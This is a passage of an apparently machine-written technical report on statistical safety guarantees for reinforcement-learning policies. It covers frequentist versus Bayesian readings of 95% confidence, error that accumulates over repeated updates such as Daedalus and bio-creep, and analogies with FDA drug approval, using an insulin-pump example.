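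A single hospital has only one p-value, so it can't estimate the base rate this way. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) explains that a false discovery rate still makes sense for one hypothesis in a Bayesian formulation. The hospital would then have to state a prior probability that the candidate was unsafe.

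## Does 95% confidence mean a 95% chance that this policy is safe?

A hospital that states a prior probability can calculate how likely its new policy is to be safe, given the data it has. A safety test alone doesn't supply that number, although "95% confidence" sounds as if it should. The two-level guarantee is a *frequentist* statement, meaning that its probability is a long-run frequency, here over data sets:

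> for every environment: Pr over D ( J(a(D)) ≤ τ ) ≥ 1 − δ

The environment, such as a patient's metabolism, is fixed but unknown, and the data vary. A *Bayesian* starts instead with a *prior*, a probability distribution over the environments that might be the real one, and uses the data to update it to a *posterior*. The Bayesian statement about a policy π is

> for the data in hand: Pr over environments ( J(π) ≤ τ | D ) ≥ 1 − δ

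*Beyond Confidence Regions* (Petrik and Russell, 2019) explains that the frequentist approach treats the environment as fixed and the data as random, while the Bayesian approach does the opposite. The frequentist claim is about coverage, meaning how often the guarantee would be correct across possible datasets, and it holds whatever this patient's metabolism is like. The Bayesian claim, called *credibility*, is that given these records and this prior, the probability that this policy is safe for this patient is at least 95%.

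### "Safe" in 2015 and in 2019

The researchers who developed Seldonian algorithms have described safety in both ways. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas and colleagues call a policy safe if they can ensure with confidence 1−δ that it performs well enough. They add that this is "a statement about our belief concerning that policy given the observed data", not about the policy itself. The algorithm should return the best policy that is safe in this sense.

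The supplement to their 2019 paper dismisses the idea of a probability that a fixed policy is safe, and it also rejects requiring a high enough *belief* in the policy's safety.

The two texts disagree less than they seem to. The 2015 algorithm has no prior, so "belief" there means only that a confidence bound met the threshold. The 2015 paper also warns about testing two candidates on the same data, and the 2019 objection extends that warning to any number of policies.

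### The objection, premise by premise

Let Θ be the set of possible policies, |Θ| their number, and B(π is safe | D) the strength of the belief. The argument runs as follows:

1. The algorithm may return any policy for which B(π is safe | D) ≥ 1−δ.
2. For each unsafe policy taken alone, the data are misleading enough to let it qualify on up to a fraction δ of data sets.
3. The algorithm sees the data before it chooses, so it may choose exactly the policy about which the data are misleading.
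4. Different data sets can be misleading about different policies, so the separate error probabilities can add up. By Boole's inequality, the overall error probability can't exceed their sum.
5. The algorithm can therefore return an unsafe policy with probability as high as min{1, δ|Θ|}.

With δ = 0.05, twenty unsafe policies are enough for an error on every data set when each policy's safety is judged from its own confidence bound, without correcting for the number of policies.

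The supplement also objects that the set of qualifying policies depends on the data and is therefore random, whereas a designer's goals are not. This is less convincing, because a fixed rule can still give results that depend on data. A doctor's rule to operate only if a scan shows a tumor is fixed, although which patients qualify depends on their scans. The set of candidates that would pass a Seldonian safety test is also random.

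The 2019 text refers to two definitions of the belief B but doesn't include them. They appear in an earlier version, *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, 2017). One is the likelihood Pr(D | π is safe), the probability of the data if the policy is safe. The other is 1 − Pr(D | π is unsafe). Neither is a posterior, the probability that the policy is safe given the data, which would also require a prior.

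The second definition would fail even with a single policy. Suppose 50 of 100 runs are harmful. Whatever the true rate of harm, the probability of that exact sequence of outcomes is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Subtracting this probability from 1 gives a "belief" of almost 100% that the policy is safe, even though it did harm in half of its runs. Premise 2 is false for this definition, and the error rate can far exceed δ|Θ|.

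### Selection and a correct posterior

With a real posterior, choosing among many policies does no damage on average. Once the data are given, a(D) is one particular policy, and its posterior probability of being unsafe is at most δ however many others the algorithm considered. Averaging over all data sets then gives

> Pr( a(D) is unsafe ) = E over D [ Pr( a(D) is unsafe | D ) ] ≤ δ

The probability on the left is taken over both the data and the environment, with the environment drawn from the prior. Because the limit holds for each data set separately, it also holds when we consider only the policies that are returned. A safety test gives no such limit for those policies.

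Suppose a manufacturer has 27 candidates for each patient. A candidate causes harm on either 1% of days, which counts as safe, or 10%, which doesn't. The prior gives each candidate a 10% chance of being unsafe, independently of the others, and each one runs for ten simulated days. After ten days without harm, the posterior probability that a candidate is unsafe is

> 0.1 × 0.9¹⁰ / ( 0.1 × 0.9¹⁰ + 0.9 × 0.99¹⁰ ) ≈ 4.1%

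A candidate with a clean record therefore qualifies at the 95% level, but a single harmful day would lower its probability of being safe to 68%. If patients vary as the prior assumes, 4.1% of the returned policies are unsafe, no matter how the manufacturer chooses among the candidates with clean records.

If all 27 candidates are unsafe for a patient, each still has a 35% chance of ten clean days, so at least one qualifies on more than 99.99% of data sets. The algorithm therefore almost always returns an unsafe policy for this patient, and each time it reports a 95.9% chance of safety. The prior assigns almost no probability to such patients because it treats the candidates' safety as independent. But all 27 act on the same metabolism, so a patient who reacts badly to one may well react badly to all.

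A smaller error in the prior also does harm. If half of all candidates were unsafe instead of a tenth, the manufacturer would still report 4.1%, but 28% of returned policies would be unsafe.

The supplement is therefore right that a constraint on belief can't guarantee a low error rate in every environment. But the factor |Θ| comes from adding up separate confidence bounds and doesn't appear in a correct posterior.

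### No harm in 100 runs

A simple case shows how much the prior can matter. A candidate has completed 100 runs without harm, and the user accepts a rate of harm of at most 3%. The exact binomial bound uses no prior. The other three rows of the table use different priors for the unknown rate:

| Method | Chance before the data that the rate is at most 3% | 95% upper limit after 100 clean runs | Chance after the data that the rate is at most 3% |
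|---|---|---|---|
| Exact binomial | not defined | 2.95% | not defined (the candidate passes) |
| Uniform prior | 3% | 2.92% | 95.4% |
| Jeffreys' prior | 11% | 1.9% | 98.7% |
| Skeptical prior | 11% | 3.9% | 87.5% |

The uniform prior treats all rates from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. After 100 clean runs, it has the same effect as one extra clean run, so the upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/101) instead of 1 − 0.05^(1/100). Under this prior, someone who read 95% confidence as a 95% chance of safety would be almost exactly right. Perezgonzalez (2017) suggests in a commentary that confidence and Bayesian intervals may not differ in practice when the prior is uninformative.

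That depends on which uninformative prior the user picks. Jeffreys' prior, another standard default, puts more weight on rates near 0% and 100%, and its upper limit is about a third lower. But this smaller limit is more likely to fall below the true rate. If the true rate were 2%, all 100 runs would be clean in 13% of data sets, and the 1.9% limit would be too low each time.

The skeptical prior is a beta distribution with parameters 2 and 18, which has a mean of 10%. Before the data, it gives the same 11% chance of a rate below 3% as Jeffreys' prior does. The two give different results after the data because Jeffreys' prior puts much of that 11% very close to zero, where clean records are most likely, while the skeptical prior puts hardly any there. The answer to "how likely is it that the policy is safe?" therefore depends on the user's prior as well as the data.

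### The dispute over confidence intervals

Statisticians have argued about this since Jerzy Neyman introduced confidence intervals in the 1930s. In *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015) call it the "Fundamental Confidence Fallacy" to infer that a particular interval has a 95% chance of being right because the procedure that produced it is right 95% of the time. Their simplest counterexample is a procedure that estimates a mean from two observations. The interval contains all real numbers if the first observation is larger than the second, and is empty otherwise. This is a valid 50% confidence procedure, but anyone who sees the interval knows whether it contains the mean.

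Morey and colleagues quote Neyman denying that the 95% applies to a particular interval. He thought that users decide to *behave* as if the true value were inside, without forming any belief about it. *The Bayesian lens and Bayesian blinkers* goes further and calls the meaning of an interval, once it contains actual numbers, "impossible to describe". Replication Index's *The Fallacy of Placing Confidence in Bayesian Salvation* (2018) asks how likely it is that a group of psychologists discovered a fundamental flaw in confidence intervals after 80 years, but Neyman had already denied that the 95% applies to a particular interval.

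The disagreement goes beyond the word "probability". *Continued misinterpretation of confidence intervals* (Morey et al., 2015) replaces it with a nonsense word, "bunky", and still reaches a contradiction. Suppose a sample of ten people gives a 95% t-interval from 0.1 to 0.4. Since 95% of such intervals contain the true mean, this one is 95% bunky. If we then learn that the sample's standard deviation is 1.4 times the true one, the same interval is also 99.8% bunky, because 99.8% of t-intervals from samples like that contain the true mean. Even without knowing the true standard deviation, we can say that wide t-intervals contain the true mean more than 95% of the time and narrow ones less often.

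The same applies to a safety test. If the costs in a sample happen to vary unusually little, the t-test's margin is narrow, and upper bounds with narrow margins fail more than 5% of the time even when the costs are normally distributed. A physician who sees a narrow margin therefore has a reason to doubt the 95%.

García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2016), in *The Interpretation of Scholars' Interpretations of Confidence Intervals*, defend a limited form of the everyday reading. They compare an interval to a scratch-off ticket that nobody can scratch. The claim that the interval contains the true value comes from a population of claims of which 95% are true, so in their view it has a 0.95 probability of being true. This is reasonable for someone who knows only the procedure behind the claim. A physician usually also knows other facts, such as how wide the margin is or how seldom the search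 finds a safe policy, and each of these places the claim in a smaller population with a different share of true claims.

They also criticized an earlier survey because all six of its statements about an interval were false, so agreeing with any of them counted as a misunderstanding. When they added two correct statements, master's students endorsed the correct ones more readily than the false ones. Still, *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) found that people often read a confidence interval as a range that contains the true value with the stated probability. It reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, including statisticians and methodology instructors. Patients who hear "95% safe" are unlikely to interpret it more accurately.

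### Choosing a policy with a posterior

Bayesian methods for policy improvement put the posterior into the choice of policy. Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, studied criteria based on percentiles of a policy's performance when the environment is uncertain. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) states one such criterion, which chooses a policy π together with a promised return y:

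> maximize y, subject to Pr over environments ( expected return of π ≥ y | D ) ≥ 1 − δ

This constraint applies to a belief, represented by a proper posterior. If the best y is disappointingly low, the user knows before deployment and can keep the baseline.

*Evolving Robustness–Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (2026) gives an example of how the percentile criterion differs from maximizing the average. With numbers filled in, a cautious action is certain to earn 5 in total. A risky action earns 9 if the environment is favorable, which has a posterior probability of 90%, and loses 18 otherwise. The risky action averages 6.3, so a policy that maximizes the average takes it and has a 10% chance of doing 23 worse than the cautious action. With δ = 0.05, the percentile criterion chooses the cautious action.

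Delage and Mannor showed that some forms of percentile optimization can be solved efficiently and others are intractable. A common approximation is to build a set of plausible environments and choose the policy that does best in the worst of them. Petrik and Russell compare building this set with Hoeffding's inequality, which gives a frequentist guarantee, to building it from the posterior, which gives a Bayesian one. Both guarantees hold for all policies at once, as in the proof for SPIBB, so neither needs the factor |Θ|.

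Petrik and Russell argue that a guarantee for all policies is more than a Bayesian user needs, because it only has to hold for the policy the algorithm returns. Their method, RSVF, works in rounds:

1. Start with a guess at how valuable each state is.
2. For each state and action, build a small set of transition probabilities that gives a safe lower bound for every guess so far.
3. Find the best policy for the worst case within these sets, and calculate the state values it implies.
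4. If the sets are also large enough for these new values, stop. Otherwise, add the values to the list of guesses and repeat from step 2.

The rounds may never end, in which case the algorithm can fall back on the larger posterior-based sets.

In a test with one action and five possible next states, Petrik and Russell generated 200 data sets of each size and calculated 95% lower bounds. The bounds from the Hoeffding and posterior-based sets were never too high, so they were more conservative than necessary. RSVF's bounds were too high about 5% of the time, as intended. In two larger problems, none of the three methods gave a bound that was too high, so even RSVF was too conservative. In the five-state test, the true environment came from the same prior that the Bayesian methods used. The test therefore confirms that RSVF is calibrated when its prior is right, but does not show what happens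 when the prior is wrong.

*Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that even posterior-based sets with an optimized shape can produce a policy that is suboptimal under the percentile criterion.

Several recent methods use a posterior without any confidence level. *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) looks for the policy with the best average performance over the posterior. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) constructs an example where this outperforms optimizing for the worst case. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes policies that keep updating their posterior after deployment and treat untried actions as uncertain rather than bad. Such a policy can correct its mistakes, but some of a patient's early doses may be experiments.

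Averaging over all plausible environments takes a lot of computation. In *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief*, Lin, Wang and Zheng (2026) instead use a weighted combination of a subset of models, and guarantee that the policy improves steadily until the algorithm converges. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) proves local improvement for a fixed posterior. Both results are about the progress of the optimization and don't limit the probability that the final policy is unsafe. If the posterior is wrong, a policy can improve under it while getting worse for the patient.

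Bayesian tools can also support a frequentist guarantee. The robot-learning method of Vignola and colleagues samples possible environments from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, and requires the policy to be safe in all the sampled environments. But its guarantee applies to a fixed, unknown environment, which is assumed to differ from an initial model by no more than a known amount. Vignola and colleagues note that without prior knowledge no policy could be certified as safe. Their method therefore also needs prior knowledge, but uses it to limit which environments are possible rather than to weight them by probability.

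### One patient and one decision

Suppose a physician has to decide whether one patient should switch to the new policy. One argument for the frequentist reading is that its 5% limit holds however unusual the patient is, provided the test's assumptions are met, and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. A manufacturer that stands to profit could choose a favorable prior, whereas a regulator can fix δ and the test before any data arrive. But once the policy has passed, the physician has only Neyman's advice to act as if it were safe.

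The Bayesian reading gives the physician a probability that the policy is safe, which can be weighed against the possible harm and benefit. If an unsafe policy would do ten times as much harm as a safe one would do good, switching is worthwhile only when the probability of safety is above 10/11, or about 91%. After the 100 clean runs in the earlier example, the physician should switch under the uniform prior (95.4%) or Jeffreys' prior (98.7%), but not under the skeptical one (87.5%). The exact test passes the policy whatever the prior, and would do so even if the possible harm were a thousand times the benefit.

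For a high-stakes decision, it seems best to require the frequentist test and then calculate the posterior under several priors, including a skeptical one that the manufacturer didn't choose. If the results conflict, collecting more data may be easier than settling whose prior is right. In this example, 14 more clean runs would raise the skeptic's probability that the policy is safe above 91%.

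## How does risk add up over repeated updates?

An insulin pump keeps recording after a new policy is in place, so within months there is enough new data to run the algorithm again. The guarantees for Seldonian algorithms and SPIBB cover a single run on one data set. Over a series of runs, the chance of at least one error grows, and the policy's quality can decline even if no test makes an error.

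### Rerunning the safety test

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* includes an algorithm for repeated updates. Thomas and colleagues named it Daedalus, after the mythical craftsman who urged his son Icarus to be careful. It works as follows:

1. Start a list of accepted policies that contains only the initial one.
2. Run the policy on the list with the best estimated performance for a fixed number of trajectories. Put a fifth of them in the training set and the rest in the test set.
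3. Search for a candidate with the training set and apply the safety test.
4. If the candidate passes and looks better than every policy on the list, add it and empty the test set.
5. Go back to step 2.

Repeated updates help because better policies produce more informative data about policies that are better still. With 200 trajectories in Mountain Car, a single run of the procedure reached an average return of about 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. A variant of Daedalus, which repeats the procedure, reached between 0.7 and 0.86 with the same number of trajectories.

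At each update, Daedalus accepts an unsafe policy with probability at most δ. Over k updates, Boole's inequality gives

> Pr( at least one unsafe policy accepted ) ≤ min( 1, kδ )

A thousand episodes under one policy use up δ only once, but every update is a new test that can fail.

The 2015 paper gave this bound as min{1, 2δ}, which is correct only for two updates. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, replaced the 2 with k, the number of updates, and credited Dohyun P. Kim with finding the mistake. For δ = 0.05 and 20 updates, the original formula gives 10%, while the corrected one gives 100% and so places no limit on the risk.

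The erratum adds that Boole's bound may be too high. If the updates were independent, the probability would be at most 1 − (1 − δ)^k, but they share training data, and Thomas leaves open whether the smaller bound still holds. For δ = 0.05 the two compare as follows:

| Updates | kδ | 1 − (1 − δ)^k |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 9.75% |
| 5 | 25% | 23% |
| 10 | 50% | 40% |
| 20 | 100% | 64% |

The smaller bound holds if every test uses only new records. Each test then errs with probability at most δ, regardless of what happened in earlier rounds or which training data produced the candidate, so the chance of getting through k rounds without an error is at least (1 − δ)^k. Daedalus as printed doesn't meet this condition because it empties the test set only after accepting a policy. After a rejection, the next candidate is tested on some of the same records.

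Both columns describe the worst case, in which every candidate is unsafe and close enough to the limit to pass 5% of the time. An error may also be temporary, because Daedalus re-estimates the performance of every policy on its list in each round. A bad policy stays on the list but can be replaced by another after one batch of trajectories.

### When old test data help to choose the candidate

Emptying the test set discards data that would narrow the margin. In the Mountain Car experiment, each round added 50 trajectories, about 40 of them for testing. After 18 rounds, an algorithm that kept all its test data would have about 720 test trajectories instead of 40, and a margin less than a quarter as wide.

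Thomas and colleagues therefore proposed Daedalus2, which never empties the test set. In the insulin case, the first month's test records would determine whether the first candidate passes, and therefore which policy collects the second month's records. The algorithm uses those new records to choose a second candidate, then tests it on test records from both months. It therefore tests the second candidate partly on records that influenced its selection. The weighted returns may then be wrong on average, so the proof fails. The proof still holds for Daedalus2 with the truncated inequality until the policy first changes, because the initial policy collects all the data up to that point, regardless of the test results.

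The researchers accept this flaw because they think it has little influence and that a growing test set is a large benefit. They expect the caution built into the truncated inequality to far outweigh the error.

A rough count supports reusing old test data. Suppose that old test records affect later candidates only through the verdicts "pass" and "fail". By update 20 there have been 19 verdicts, which could have led to at most 2¹⁹ (about 524,000) different candidates. To be valid for all of them, and for all 20 updates, the test would have to run at an error probability of 0.05/(20 × 2¹⁹). With Hoeffding's inequality, this requires about 6.4 times as much data as one test at 5%, but by then the test set is 20 times as large. Even with this correction, the margin would be about 40% as wide as that of a test on the newest batch alone at an error probability of 0.05/20. Daedalus2 makes no such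 correction, and it also uses test records to rank policies, so the count is an argument for reusing data in general, not a proof for this algorithm.

Daedalus2's measured error rate in Mountain Car was below 0.6%. The paper defines this rate as the probability that a policy was wrongly declared safe, which sounds like a rate per policy, not per run. If so, the risk could add up to as much as 11% over 18 rounds, still far below the 90% upper bound given by kδ.

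### Losing a little each time

A series of updates can also do damage even when every test is correct. Suppose the baseline causes hypoglycemia on 10% of days, and each update is allowed to raise that rate by up to half a percentage point. After 20 updates the rate could be 20% without any update breaking the rule. SPIBB's permitted loss ζ can accumulate in the same way if each new policy becomes the next baseline. If every policy has to stay within half a point of the *original* baseline, the rate can't exceed 10.5% however many updates there are. Daedalus avoids this drift in the experiments by keeping its performance floor at the initial policy's estimated level.

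Drug researchers call such drift *bio-creep*. A *non-inferiority trial* tests whether a new drug is at most slightly worse than an existing one. If each new drug is compared only with the last one that passed, the standard can fall from trial to trial.

In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated the same process for diagnostic software. They measured *sensitivity*, the share of sick patients the software identifies as sick, and *specificity*, the share of healthy patients it identifies as healthy. An update was acceptable if it lost no more than five percentage points on either measure and improved at least one.

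In the first simulation, each proposed model lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, with the two measures taking turns. Any one of these changes is acceptable, but two in a row lower both measures by 1.25 points. The simulation had 200 time points and 50 repetitions. In the second, the proposals improved for 15 time points and then alternated between getting worse and getting better every ten, up to time point 100. The table gives the average specificity and sensitivity of the model in use at the end:

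| Approval rule | Steady decline | Ups and downs |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.7% / 78.8% | 69.7% / 69.7% |
| Compare with the latest approved model | 71.9% / 71.5% | 80.1% / 80.1% |
| Compare with the original model | 77.8% / 77.9% | 74.9% / 74.9% |
| Compare with every approved model | 78.1% / 77.8% | 79.9% / 79.9% |

Under steady decline, the rule that compared each proposal with the latest model approved about nine updates per run. The final model would miss 285 of every 1,000 sick patients, compared with 212 for the original. These proposals were designed to cause bio-creep, so the result shows that it can happen but doesn't show how common it is. But Feng and colleagues point out that a manufacturer could produce such a series of proposals in good faith, for example by making the software cheaper or simpler, or by repeatedly overfitting to its training data.

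The second simulation shows that a fixed baseline doesn't protect the gains made along the way. Once the model had improved, almost any proposal beat the original, so about 42 updates passed per run, including many that reversed earlier gains. The final model was still better than the original, which is all a fixed baseline is meant to ensure. Users of Daedalus can address this weakness by raising the baseline to the estimated performance of the best policy so far.

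Comparing each proposal with every approved model worked well in both simulations. The rule starts with the oldest model and stops at the first failed comparison, which lets it run each comparison at the full error level. It also limits the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any window of 15 time points. However, it slows down good updates. When each proposal was four points better than the model in use, the rule reached almost the same final accuracy as the comparison with the latest model, but its average sensitivity over the whole period was 75.3% instead of 77.1%.

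None of this holds if the ranking of the models changes over time. In a further simulation, proposals that were worse on average looked better at certain moments. The strict rule ended with a sensitivity of 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for software that was never updated. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) confirms that online tests of this kind control errors only if the data distribution stays the same, and studies approval rules for changing conditions.

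### Rules for updating medical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) traditionally approved only "locked" algorithms, which can't change after approval. In 2019 it proposed that a company could submit two documents in advance, one describing the changes it expects to make and the other describing how it will check them. Once the FDA had approved both, the company could release those changes without a new review. Feng and colleagues note that the proposal didn't specify how the checks should work, and designed their approval rules to fill this gap. In 2022 Congress gave such plans a legal basis under the name *predetermined change control plan*.

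For a plan of this kind, the choice of reference model matters as much as the error level. A plan that compares each version only with the previous one would allow bio-creep even with perfect tests. Feng and colleagues also concluded that their error-controlling rules couldn't control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updating. They suggest that experts review the software thoroughly every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between. Their study covers software that diagnoses patients, not software that chooses a treatment, such as an insulin dose.

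### Keeping the total at δ

If the number of updates is known in advance, each test can run at δ/k, and the errors then add up to at most δ. If it isn't known, the algorithm can give update k an error probability of

> δ_k = 6δ / (π²k²)

The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6, so these shares add up to exactly δ over infinitely many updates. For δ = 0.05, the table shows how many runs without harm are needed to certify that a policy causes harm in at most 1% of runs. A single test at 5% needs 299 such runs.

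| Update | Error probability | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 348 |
| 5 | 0.12% | 668 |
| 20 | 0.0076% | 944 |
| 100 | 0.0003% | 1,265 |

The number of runs needed rises slowly as δ shrinks because it depends on the logarithm of 1/δ. With new test records for each of 20 updates, the total is about 15,400 clean runs. Dividing δ equally among the 20 would reduce this to about 11,900, but requires committing to a number of updates. Testing each at 5% would take about 6,000. New records remove the influence of old test data on later candidates, but the errors of the separate tests still add up.

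The supplement to the 2019 paper sets a more ambitious goal, which is to keep the probability of *ever* deploying an unsafe solution at or below δ, even over infinitely many runs. Thomas and colleagues suggest that *confidence sequences* may make this feasible. An ordinary confidence bound is valid at one sample size chosen in advance. A confidence sequence is a series of bounds U₁, U₂, U₃, … of which all are correct together with high probability:

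> Pr( J ≤ Uₙ for every n ) ≥ 1 − δ

Suppose an algorithm tests the same candidate again after each new batch of data. With an ordinary 95% test, a candidate just above the limit is almost certain to pass eventually, because each test gives it another chance. With a 95% confidence sequence, the chance that it ever passes is at most 5%.

The betting method described earlier produces a confidence sequence. At half the maximum stake, it needed about twice as many clean runs as the exact test for a fixed sample size, but the user can stop as soon as the evidence is sufficient.

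A confidence sequence for one candidate policy covers only that candidate. An algorithm that keeps proposing new policies would need a separate sequence for each, with its own share of δ, and would have to fix each candidate before looking at the data that test it. The supplement leaves open how to reuse the training and test data across runs.

### Allowing some errors, or hiding the test data

The shares δ_k become tiny in a long series, and statisticians call the resulting loss of power "alpha-death". One remedy is the strict rule of Feng and colleagues, which makes the error probability used on a test available again once the test has left the 15-point window. This keeps approvals possible, but the guarantee covers only one window at a time, so over 200 time points it would allow two or three bad approvals on average.

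*Online false discovery control* instead limits the share of accepted updates that are bad. Each accepted update adds to the error budget for later tests, so a system that improves often can keep testing at a reasonable significance level. A 5% limit would still allow about five bad updates in every hundred accepted, which might be tolerable for a website's advertisements but much less so for insulin doses.

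A manufacturer could also manipulate such a ratio by switching back and forth between two models that are each acceptable compared with the other, collecting harmless approvals to offset bad ones. Feng and colleagues therefore divide the number of bad approvals by one plus the number of *benchmarks*, which are models that have proved superior to the previous benchmark. In the simulation with large improvements, using this weaker guarantee raised average sensitivity only from 75.3% to 75.7%.

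In 2015, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues published the *reusable holdout*, a method for reusing test data. The search for a candidate has no direct access to the test data. For each question, the method compares the answer from the training data with the answer from the test data. If the two are close, it returns the training answer, which reveals almost nothing about the test data. Otherwise it returns the test answer with random noise added. The noise makes the answers less precise, and the test data can no longer be used after a limited number of disagreements.

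In the 2019 supplement, Thomas and colleagues list this method among their open questions, as a possible way to test several candidates instead of one. Large importance weights would make it harder to use, because hiding the effect of a single heavily weighted trajectory takes a lot of noise. A holdout also can't evaluate an update that relies on a measurement missing from the old records, such as a new blood test.

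### Algorithms that update hundreds of times

Learning algorithms often change their policy after every batch of episodes. In *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025) present an algorithm that estimates the current policy's expected cost and how that cost changes with the policy's parameters. It then chooses a step that should keep the next policy's expected cost within the limit. With enough new episodes per update, the next policy is safe with probability at least 1−2δ.

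"Anytime" means that a user can stop training at any point and have a policy that is probably safe, not that every policy along the way was safe. At 95% confidence per update, a run of 1,500 updates could include 75 unsafe policies on average. Mestres and colleagues mention that their result implies a guarantee for a whole run, but they don't work it out. By Boole's inequality, limiting the chance of failure per update, 2δ, to 0.05/1,500 is enough for 95% confidence in all 1,500 updates. In their formula, the number of episodes grows with the logarithm of d/δ, where d is the number of parameters. With about 800 parameters, as in their simplest experiment, each update would need about 1.7 times as many episodes as for 95% confidence in that update alone.

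In that experiment, a simulated vehicle learned to reach a target without hitting obstacles. Over five runs of 1,500 updates with 100 episodes each, 99.96% of the policies were safe, so about three of the 7,500 were unsafe. This is far better than the theory requires, but the count relies on the algorithm's own cost estimates, so errors in those estimates affect it. Each run took 150,000 episodes, which is easy in a simulator but impossible with one patient.

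Vignola and colleagues rely on two events that cover the whole learning process, so they don't need to divide δ among updates. The first is that the true environment stays within the estimated confidence bands in every episode. The second is that at least one of the environments sampled at the start is close to the true one. Each event fails with probability at most δ. If both hold, every policy meets the limit on expected cost, however many updates there are.

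This approach replaces repeated testing with prior knowledge, which must include at least one policy that is safe in every environment the user considers possible. The algorithm can also need many sampled environments, about 3 million for δ = 0.05 if only one in a million is close enough to the true one. Vignola and colleagues found that far fewer were enough to obtain safe policies in practice, but the proof doesn't cover these smaller numbers.

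*Conformal Policy Control* extends its averaged guarantee to many rounds. It reuses the records from all earlier rounds, weighting them to account for how each round's policy depended on earlier results. Computing the exact weights is impractical because they involve every order in which the records could have arrived, and ten records already have about 3.6 million possible orders. The cap is always relative to the initial safe policy, not the previous round's, so small departures don't accumulate unnoticed.

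Expected losses add up across rounds, even if the rounds depend on one another. If the expected loss in each round is at most 1%, the expected total over 20 rounds is at most 20%, and no correction for repeated testing is necessary. If each round has one action, and the loss is 1 when there is harm and 0 otherwise, the chance of any harm in the 20 rounds is also at most 20%. But the guarantee doesn't provide a separate confidence level for the claim that all 20 policies were safe.

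## What does the approval of medicines show about individual risk?

Regulators have approved medicines based on average results for decades. A company runs a trial, a regulator accepts a small chance of error, and doctors then give the drug to people who weren't in the trial. This procedure resembles a Seldonian safety test, and in both, a good average result doesn't guarantee a good outcome for any one person.

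### What a confirmatory trial establishes

A confirmatory trial usually assigns patients at random to a new drug or to a comparison treatment, such as a placebo. The null hypothesis is that the drug is no better on average, and the trial succeeds if its results would be unlikely under that hypothesis. Companies commonly test at a one-sided level of 0.025, according to the FDA's draft guideline *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026). A drug with no effect then has at most a 2.5% chance of appearing effective. The chance that a drug with the hoped-for effect succeeds is called the trial's *power*, and is conventionally 80% or 90%, according to another FDA draft guideline, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026).

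For many years the FDA normally expected two such trials. An inert drug would succeed in both about 6 times in 10,000 (0.025²), compared with 250 times in 10,000 for one trial. Prasad and Makary (2026), in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, announced on the agency's behalf that one trial plus confirmatory evidence would now be the default. They argue that knowing how a drug works and measuring its effects on the body can provide the assurance a second trial used to give. The June guideline adds that when there is little prior reason to expect a drug to work, a single trial at the 0.025 level may not be strict enough.

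The FDA had moved in this direction well before the announcement. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, cataloged 6,763 studies of drugs approved between 2016 and 2024 and found that from 2017 the most common number of studies behind an approval was one. Kaplan worries about the evidence for safety as well as effectiveness. Prasad and Makary's calculation covers only effectiveness, but a second trial also adds patients in whom a rare harm could show up.

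The Bayesian guideline lets a company define success as

> Pr( d > a ) > c

where d is the drug's average effect, a the smallest effect that counts as a benefit, and c the required posterior probability. Unlike the 2.5% error rate, this posterior probability applies to the drug in question. But the FDA describes d as a "population-level summary", so even complete certainty about d would leave open what happens to any one patient.

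### Where the two kinds of randomness appear

The parts of a drug approval correspond closely to those of a safety test:

| Policy improvement | Drug approval |
|---|---|
| Candidate policy, fixed before the safety test | Drug and dose, fixed before the confirmatory trial |
| Test data | The trial's patients, their random assignment and their outcomes |
| Expected cost J | Average effect in the population |
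| δ | 2.5% chance that a drug without benefit succeeds |
| No Solution Found | No approval |
| One trajectory | One patient treated later |

Researchers use earlier, smaller trials to search for a tolerable dose and for signs of an effect. They then test the result on new patients in the confirmatory trial.

Data randomness comes from which patients join the trial and which of them receive the drug. It can lead a regulator to approve a useless drug, and the 2.5% error rate limits that risk. Trajectory randomness corresponds to the variation among patients treated later, which the error rate doesn't cover.

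The match is closest when the trial's patients resemble those treated later. Trials often exclude some people for safety reasons, but the FDA asks companies not to exclude groups without a scientific justification. The agency also notes that the chance of a wrong conclusion depends on the prior probability that the drug works and on the trial's power, as the predictive value of a safety test does.

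"Safe" has a different meaning here too. Since every drug has side effects, the FDA calls a drug safe if its benefits outweigh its risks when people use it as the label describes. A drug can meet this standard and still seriously injure some of the people who take it correctly.

### How many patients can a beneficial drug harm?

Suppose that 50% of patients recover without a drug and 60% recover with it, and that the trial was large enough to make these figures exact. It is tempting to conclude that the drug helps 10% of patients and makes no difference to the rest. But the trial compares different people, and nobody can observe how the same person would have fared under the other treatment. Every patient belongs to one of four types, and h is the share who would recover only without the drug:

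| Type of patient | Share | Least possible harm | Greatest possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovers either way | 50% − h | 50% | 10% |
| Recovers only with the drug | 10% + h | 10% | 50% |
| Recovers only without the drug | h | 0% | 40% |
| Recovers neither way | 40% − h | 40% | 0% |

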